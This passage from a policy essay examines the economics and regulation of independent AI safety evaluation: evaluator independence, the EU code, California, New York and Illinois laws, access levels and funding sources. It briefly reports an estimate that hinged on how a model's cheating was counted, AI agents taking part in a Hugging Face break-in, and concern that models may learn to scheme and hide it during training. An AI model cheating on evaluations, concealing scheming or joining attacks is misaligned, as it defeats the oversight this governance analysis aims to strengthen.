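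Assigning AI safety evaluators to labs at random would be difficult. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were doing much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that dedicated organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating frontier AI safety. Many of these organisations specialise, so a random draw might send experts on biological weapons to test a model for deception.

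But much of the benefit may come from the lab not making the choice of evaluator. If an outside body decided who assessed the lab next, an evaluator would not have to fear that the lab would drop it for reporting bad news. This could work even with only two qualified evaluators, which could take turns. With just one, the outside body could not replace an evaluator that became too close to the lab.

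This also assumes that the lab can't refuse the evaluator it gets. Gujarat could close a plant that didn't submit an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. A lab with no legal duty to accept an evaluator could decline.

For AI evaluators, time is the equivalent of Gujarat's fixed fee. An evaluator that usually gets only a few days, as Irregular does, may not have enough time to do the work properly. It would then be tempted to cut corners, like an auditor paid $480 for an $800 job, even if the money came from a neutral fund.

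The accuracy bonus would be the hardest part to copy. Auditors in Gujarat measured quantities with a legal limit, and a second team could measure them the same way. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators use different methods and often don't state what would count as passing. Even one evaluator's result can depend on its choice of method. For example, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. If evaluators earned a bonus for agreeing with a second evaluator, they might learn to report the result they expected the other to report.

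One alternative is to test evaluators on problems with known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could similarly have ten flaws hidden in a copy of a lab's monitoring system. If an evaluator found seven of them, along with 14 flaws that nobody had planted, there would probably be about 20 real flaws in total, and the evaluator would have missed about six. It would have missed more if the real flaws were harder to find than the planted ones.

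Repeat checks are rare in AI, but they should be possible for some work. Brundage and colleagues explain that evaluators often rely on private prompts and undocumented settings, and that labs sometimes update a model during the evaluation. But a model is easier to recheck than a factory's waste water in one respect, because the lab can save an exact copy. A second evaluator could repeat a sample of the tests on that copy if the lab gave it access and the first evaluator shared its methods in confidence. Interviews would be harder to repeat, since employees may answer differently the second time.

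Journalists, politicians and rival labs read reports on leading AI models closely, whereas the regulator in Gujarat barely read the auditors' reports. An AI evaluator that hides something therefore has more to lose if the truth comes out. But this attention also makes a bad finding more damaging to the lab. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash could encourage labs to obscure safety information and evaluators to soften their criticism.

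Public attention also does little to expose an evaluator that wrongly calls a model safe. Investors watched the rating agencies closely, but many learned how poor the ratings of mortgage securities were only when the market collapsed. If an evaluator says a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without one are weak evidence that the evaluator was right, since even a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing one probably would not have done so.

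Honest reports might not change what labs do, either. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mostly those that could expect severe penalties, while plants with smaller violations seem to have changed little. An evaluator that a lab can't choose, pay or dismiss would probably be more candid, but the lab would still need a reason to act on the evaluator's findings.

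## Rules, standards and other payers that could change the market

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The European Union's code of practice already commits its signatories to outside evaluation, with some exceptions. Both let the lab choose and pay its assessor, so they will do more to create demand for assessors than to protect one that reports bad news.

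### How each change would alter the bargaining

A requirement for outside assessment makes a lab worse off if it fails to reach a deal with an evaluator. Suppose the figures for an assessment are the same as for the monitoring tool in the earlier bargaining example, where the lab's fallback was worth 4 and the fee was 4.5. If a new law penalises labs that have only their own tests, and the penalty costs this lab 4, its fallback drops to 0 and the fee rises to 6.5. The evaluator could take some of that gain as better access or a right to publish instead of a higher fee.

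But the lab can satisfy the law by hiring any qualified evaluator. If a second evaluator offers identical work, the fee falls to the evaluator's cost of 3, with or without the duty. A duty could even make evaluators less candid. A contract that the law requires every year is worth more than an occasional one, so an evaluator has more to lose by reporting a bad finding.

A standard settles some terms before a lab and an evaluator start bargaining. Suppose it requires access that is worth 2 to the evaluator but costs the lab 3. The two sides would not have agreed to this themselves, because it cuts their combined gain from 3 to 2. They still do better with a deal than without one, so the lab grants the access and the fee falls to 2. Each side is 0.5 worse off, but outsiders get a better assessment. If the access cost the lab 6, the lab would skip the assessment unless the law required one,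 so strict standards work best alongside a legal duty to be assessed.

Another payer can end the evaluator's dependence on the lab for income. The evaluator in the earlier example stayed silent because speaking up carried a 50 per cent chance of losing a client worth 6. If 5 of that 6 were fees and someone else guaranteed them, its expected loss would fall from 3 to 0.5 and it would speak up. This works only if the payer keeps paying after the lab drops the evaluator. A fund that pays whichever evaluator the lab picks would leave the expected loss at 3.

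### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. Companies can show compliance by signing the safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must test these models and also have qualified independent evaluators test them. As MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* notes, signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, information and time.

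A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It is also exempt if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, signatories could often use this second exemption. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show in another way that it complies with the Act.

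California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require any outside assessment. Under SB 53, a developer's public report on a new model must disclose what involvement third-party evaluators had, "if any" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far evaluators were involved with each new model (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included a third-party audit, but the final version omits it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*).

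A lab can comply with either law by reporting that it used no evaluator. The reporting requirement still has some value because it prevents a lab from skipping an evaluation without disclosing it, which companies could do with METR's four-company report.

| Rule | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Whom it covers | Exemptions | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Models with systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer models; no qualified evaluator found | The Act's duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
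| California, SB 53 | No, only disclosure | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have lighter duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, only disclosure | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Academic research at accredited New York colleges; the Empire AI research consortium; lighter duties for smaller developers | In force from January 2027 |
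| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, every year | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | Developers that follow a federal rule the state has designated as equivalent | In force from January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026.

### The Illinois audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and New York have no equivalent to the law's audit requirement.

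The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with the law, which includes following the lab's own published framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is a much narrower check than whether the lab's models are safe. A lab with a vague framework could pass easily, and the law doesn't require outside testing before a release.

The audit could still have consequences that METR's reviews lack. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a lab that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, so an auditor who reports a breach gives the state attorney general grounds to sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same penalties apply to skipping the audit. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so labs will probably comply mainly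 because they don't want to be known for breaking a safety law.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. But the lab may make it read documents on the premises and limit the notes it takes. The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and must describe what it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also get the redacted copy, so they could lack some of the evidence, much like the British committee that asked Anthropic for what was missing from METR's report.

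The law prohibits payment that depends on the audit's results, and it bars an audit if the auditor or the lab has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic presumably couldn't use Goodfire as its auditor while it owns Goodfire shares. It is less clear whether Accenture's heavy use of Claude would count as a financial interest, because the law doesn't define the term.

### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, an organisation that campaigns on AI governance, has promoted a different model. According to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies would opt into certification by an independent verification organisation, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, they would get some protection from liability.

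An early version of California's SB 813 would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 has no such presumption. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and it doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier (as reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

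Dropping the presumption was probably right. It would have given labs a strong reason to seek certification, but an even stronger reason to choose a lenient verifier, whose mistakes would have made it harder for injured people to win in court. Without the presumption, though, labs have little reason to take part.

The law gives a state agency some power over verifiers. By January 2028, the agency must write the criteria for designating them and the procedures for suspending or removing them, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. A verifier may still charge market rates to the company it assesses. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, so no verifier has a designation yet. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CIO Dive).

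Other states are further behind. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia's governor signed a law in April 2026 that orders only a study of such a system, and that Connecticut's legislature then passed a pilot programme.

### Standards for access and assurance

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1 in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, covering the evaluator's independence, access and disclosures. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* quotes the standard's requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". An evaluator can cite this requirement when a lab offers too little access, but the two may disagree about what is sufficient.

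The same paper tries to make such terms more precise by describing three levels of access:

- **AL1:** The evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, and gets minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update.
- **AL2:** The evaluator also sees some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and gets substantial information. This might suit a large jump in capability.
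- **AL3:** The evaluator can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it, and gets comprehensive information. This might suit a release decision that depends on the result.

The EU code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The paper equates these with AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If that reading is correct, a signatory might satisfy the code with AL1, which offers little more than a customer gets, apart from earlier access and perhaps weaker safeguards. The levels would constrain labs much more if the European Commission specified which one each kind of release needs.

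Evaluators' access also varies in length, from no time before release to more than 20 business days, according to the paper. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, adds four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the lab tries to deceive the auditor. These labels could help readers tell a six-week review of selected records from one with months of broad access. They would also make it harder for a certifier to sell the same uninformative certificate to every lab.

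Brundage runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which has tested a way to make deep access less risky for both sides. In a pilot reported in August 2026, AVERI ran private safety prompts on a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer), so Google couldn't see the prompts and AVERI couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. MINT Lab reports that the encryption adds less than 5 per cent to computing costs, and that most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

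This could solve a problem that Apollo faced with Claude Opus 4, because a lab could run an evaluator's tests on its final model without seeing them. But the pilot used a model small enough to fit on one chip, AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped confirm that the enclave was secure. AVERI also gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score. An enclave can make a lab more willing to allow a test, but it doesn't give the evaluator the right to publish its results.

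Standards written for finished models may also fail to cover the training that produced them. In July 2026, Apollo proposed that outsiders examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data, and how the lab responded to warning signs. It argued that a tendency to scheme might appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face break-in did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training, because the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded it. A standard that covered training would have given METR grounds to object to that exclusion.

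### When the buyer writes the standard

Labs are writing standards too. OpenAI published an evaluation playbook in May 2026, and Anthropic published its own standard for independent evaluators in October. Labs' input is useful because they know which disclosures would help an attacker and how long it takes to set up access. But as buyers, they may leave out the terms they least want to grant. If a lab's version becomes the industry norm, an evaluator that asks for more will look unreasonable.

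Labs can also shape public rules. California's agency must consider standards developed by AI companies, and its working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Illinois lawmakers amended the audit requirement to address concerns from Anthropic and others. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the changes clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

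None of this shows that the rules are weak, and Anthropic was only one of several parties in Illinois. A reasonable way to check any standard is to see whether it gives evaluators something that labs have refused them in private negotiations. For example, a standard could let evaluators publish findings about models that a lab uses only internally. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI forbids this.

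### Who else could pay

| Payer | What it has done so far | Whom the evaluator would depend on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A levy on labs | New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws | The regulator, and the legislature that controls it |
| A pooled industry fund | Nothing yet; Anthropic and Brundage have raised the idea | The labs as a group |
| Governments | Institutes in the UK, the US and Singapore have tested models | Ministers for money, and usually labs for access |
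| Donors | Paid for METR's work and for tests that governments use | Donors' priorities, and labs for access and free computing |
| Insurers | Some cover for businesses that use AI agents | Insurers, who care about the claims they would have to pay |
| Enterprise customers | Bought monitoring and testing tools | Customers, who care about their own use of AI |

The best-known levy of this kind funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. Public companies pay most of its budget, in proportion to their market value. The PCAOB inspects audit firms and can punish them, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A similar levy on AI labs would pay for someone to check the evaluators, which could do a lot of good, but the evaluators would still depend on labs for fees.

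The levies in New York and Illinois are narrower still, since they cover only the cost of administering each law. A legislature could extend them to pay for the assessments. Raising $200 million a year from five labs would cost each an average of $40 million. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million in its arrangement with Accenture, so labs would struggle to argue that they couldn't afford the levy.

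A pooled fund could do the same without a law. MINT Lab reports that Brundage, asked how to finance auditing on a large scale, suggested such a fund or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". A lab could leave a voluntary fund after a bad finding, and the members might agree on a board that none of them found threatening. Five-year funding commitments and a board without a lab majority would help with both problems.

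Government institutes don't need a lab's money, but independent funding doesn't guarantee them enough time to test a model. The UK institute's short testing period with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no better than Apollo's. An institute also depends on ministers, who may want good relations with a lab that is investing in their country. It could still provide a valuable second opinion on private evaluators' work, because a lab can't threaten to end its funding.

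Donors have paid for tools as well as organisations. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, funded new tests for AI agents through a 2023 call for proposals. The UK and US institutes later used two of them, LAB-Bench and Cybench, in pre-release testing of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Donor money therefore contributed to pre-release testing, but this doesn't show that the results changed either release.

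Donor-funded evaluators can still depend on labs for computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR used the credits on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. AVERI refuses cash from frontier labs and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. With six suppliers, it depends less on any one of them, except when it needs a particular lab's model. A donor could remove much of this dependence by paying for credits at the normal price.

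Insurers could become important because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers. Illinois counts damage above $1 billion from a single incident as catastrophic. An insurer whose policy paid at most $100 million would bear less than a tenth of such a loss, so it would have too little reason to pay for preventing it. An insurer could require an evaluation before covering a lab, but a lab that found the terms too intrusive could go uninsured.

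Enterprise customers already pay for tools such as Promptfoo's. They could influence labs more by refusing to buy models that haven't had an outside assessment, since this would hurt a lab's sales. A single customer can rarely insist on that, and most would probably ask about privacy or reliability before catastrophic risk. A lab would find it harder to ignore a group of banks or hospitals with the same requirement.

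### Keeping a required audit from becoming a cheap one

Some people object that a legal duty will produce a market for cheap, lenient assessors, and they are largely right if the law does nothing more. Gujarat required pollution audits for years, and the audits were often false until researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

Illinois has protected its audits better than Gujarat did at first, but a lab can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one after a year. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, was reassured by the growing number of small specialist firms and by the large accounting firms that could do the work. More firms will help labs meet the deadline but will also make it easier to shop for a lenient auditor, as with credit ratings.

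A bill introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026) on 29 July and referred to a committee would address part of the problem. It would require an annual check on whether each large developer had followed its framework. Until 2029, developers could use any verifier that had no financial stake in the developer it checked. After that, they would have to choose one accredited by the state. The state could withdraw accreditation and stop verifiers' staff from moving straight to a lab.

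The bill's publication rules are also better than those in the Illinois law. The verifier would publish the summary itself, and officials could read the full report without redactions. The lab could still redact public documents, but the verifier would have to assess whether those redactions were lawful and whether the lab's public statements conflicted with the findings.

Accreditation makes leniency riskier if the state checks the verifier's work. Without checks, a verifier in the same position as the evaluator with a client worth 6 is better off by 2 if it stays silent about a problem. If the state rechecked a fifth of all reports, and a verifier caught hiding a problem lost an accreditation worth 20, silence would carry an expected loss of 4. The verifier would then do better to report the problem. If the state rechecked only one report in 20, the expected loss would be 1 and the verifier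 would stay silent.

Rechecking requires people who can judge the work, and a state office may struggle to hire them. The office could ask a government institute to repeat some of the tests, or use the levy to pay a second verifier. It could also choose the verifier itself and charge the lab, which is what Brundage's rule would mean in practice. New York would have a list of qualified verifiers by 2029, but the bill as introduced lets the labs choose among them.
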